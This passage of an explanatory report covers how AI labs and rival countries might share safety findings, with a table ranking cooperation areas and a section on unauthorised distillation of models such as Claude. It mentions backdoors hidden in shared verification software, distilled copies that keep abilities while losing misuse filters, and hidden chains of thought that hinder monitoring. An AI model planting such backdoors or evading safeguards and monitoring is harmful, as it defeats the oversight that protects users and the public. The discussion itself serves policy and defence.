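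Toner also recommends telling the US government directly about tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking. For sensitive commercial information, she suggests an auditor who works in the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. She argues that the information most useful to the public, such as test results and a developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, overlaps little with trade secrets. On that view, the need to protect training methods does little to justify withholding information about risks.

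### What rival countries could share

Countries that share findings face the same questions, with higher stakes. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from preventing an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

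Bucknall and colleagues looked for safety topics in AI that geopolitical rivals could work on together in a similar way. They considered four risks. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then applied these to four areas of research:

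| Area | Example | A possible problem | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a developer used to train a model | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country might push for rules that favour its own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre for safety research | A partner might use it to develop harmful systems | More challenging |
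| Evaluations | Testing models for hacking ability | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities could improve a rival's models | More challenging |

Verification research often has little effect on capabilities, because it checks a claim that someone has already made. A partner might still build a hidden weakness into the verification tools so it could cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws in them.

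Protocols are low-risk mainly because they record what the participants already know. For the same reason, cooperating on them saves little research. Joint evaluations could save much more, because each country would otherwise have to build its own, but they also reveal more. Verification may be the best opportunity, because the tools are at an early stage and both sides would have more reason to trust tools they had developed together.

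The ranking rests on the authors' judgement, not on a record of past leaks. They considered the risks of cooperation in each area but did not estimate the benefits. Because the risk depends on the project, they don't conclude that rivals should avoid the two harder areas. Testing whether a model makes false statements, for example, reveals much less than testing whether it can attack a power grid.

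American and Chinese researchers already work together on AI safety. Since 2017, American researchers' AI safety papers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most have no foreign co-authors. Cooperation between companies is harder, partly because American labs accuse Chinese ones of copying their models.

### Why distillation makes labs secretive

Labs often distil their own models, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Google, for example, makes its faster Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. The dispute is about competitors who distil a lab's models without permission. Distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), but the leading American labs' terms of service forbid using their models to train competing ones.

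Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) traces campaigns to three Chinese labs: more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

How much this helps Chinese labs is less certain. Toner said in April 2026 that distillation probably gave them some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up with American companies. Distillation can't copy a whole model, but it can speed up or replace some stages of training. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a much stronger claim. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

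The agencies may have unpublished evidence. But the number of exchanges shows how much the companies wanted the data, not how much worse their models would have been without it. Training the same model with and without the copied answers could measure this, but only the companies that have the answers could easily do it.

Distillation matters for safety because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. For instance, a model trained on Claude's answers doesn't get the misuse filter that runs alongside Claude. A lab that reveals too much to a competitor could therefore also help attackers.

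Labs have responded by revealing less about how their models reason. A model's chain of thought is especially useful for training another model, so companies usually hide the full version from users, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026). This protects the model but hinders safety research that relies on reading the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. Without it, outsiders, including rival labs that test the model through the customer interface, have to judge the model by its answers and actions.

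Other defences could mislead researchers. The US agencies advise labs to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. Safety testers, like distillers, send large numbers of similar prompts, and Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to flag some legitimate users. If a lab mistook a safety tester for a distiller, the tester might report on behaviour that ordinary customers never see. Labs could reduce this risk by registering outside testers in advance and exempting their accounts.

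The threat has also led labs to share more with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information through the Forum to detect unauthorised copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, though antitrust concerns have limited what they discuss. Anthropic says other companies had sometimes seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it identify who was responsible.

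Competitors can distill a model by training on its answers and reasoning in bulk, so labs have good reason to protect these. Lab A's two-page memo about a failed experiment contains almost no model output to train on, so fear of distillation is a poor reason to withhold it. The exact reward and model size could be valuable secrets of the kind Toner describes, but Lab A can leave those out and still warn other labs that the method failed.
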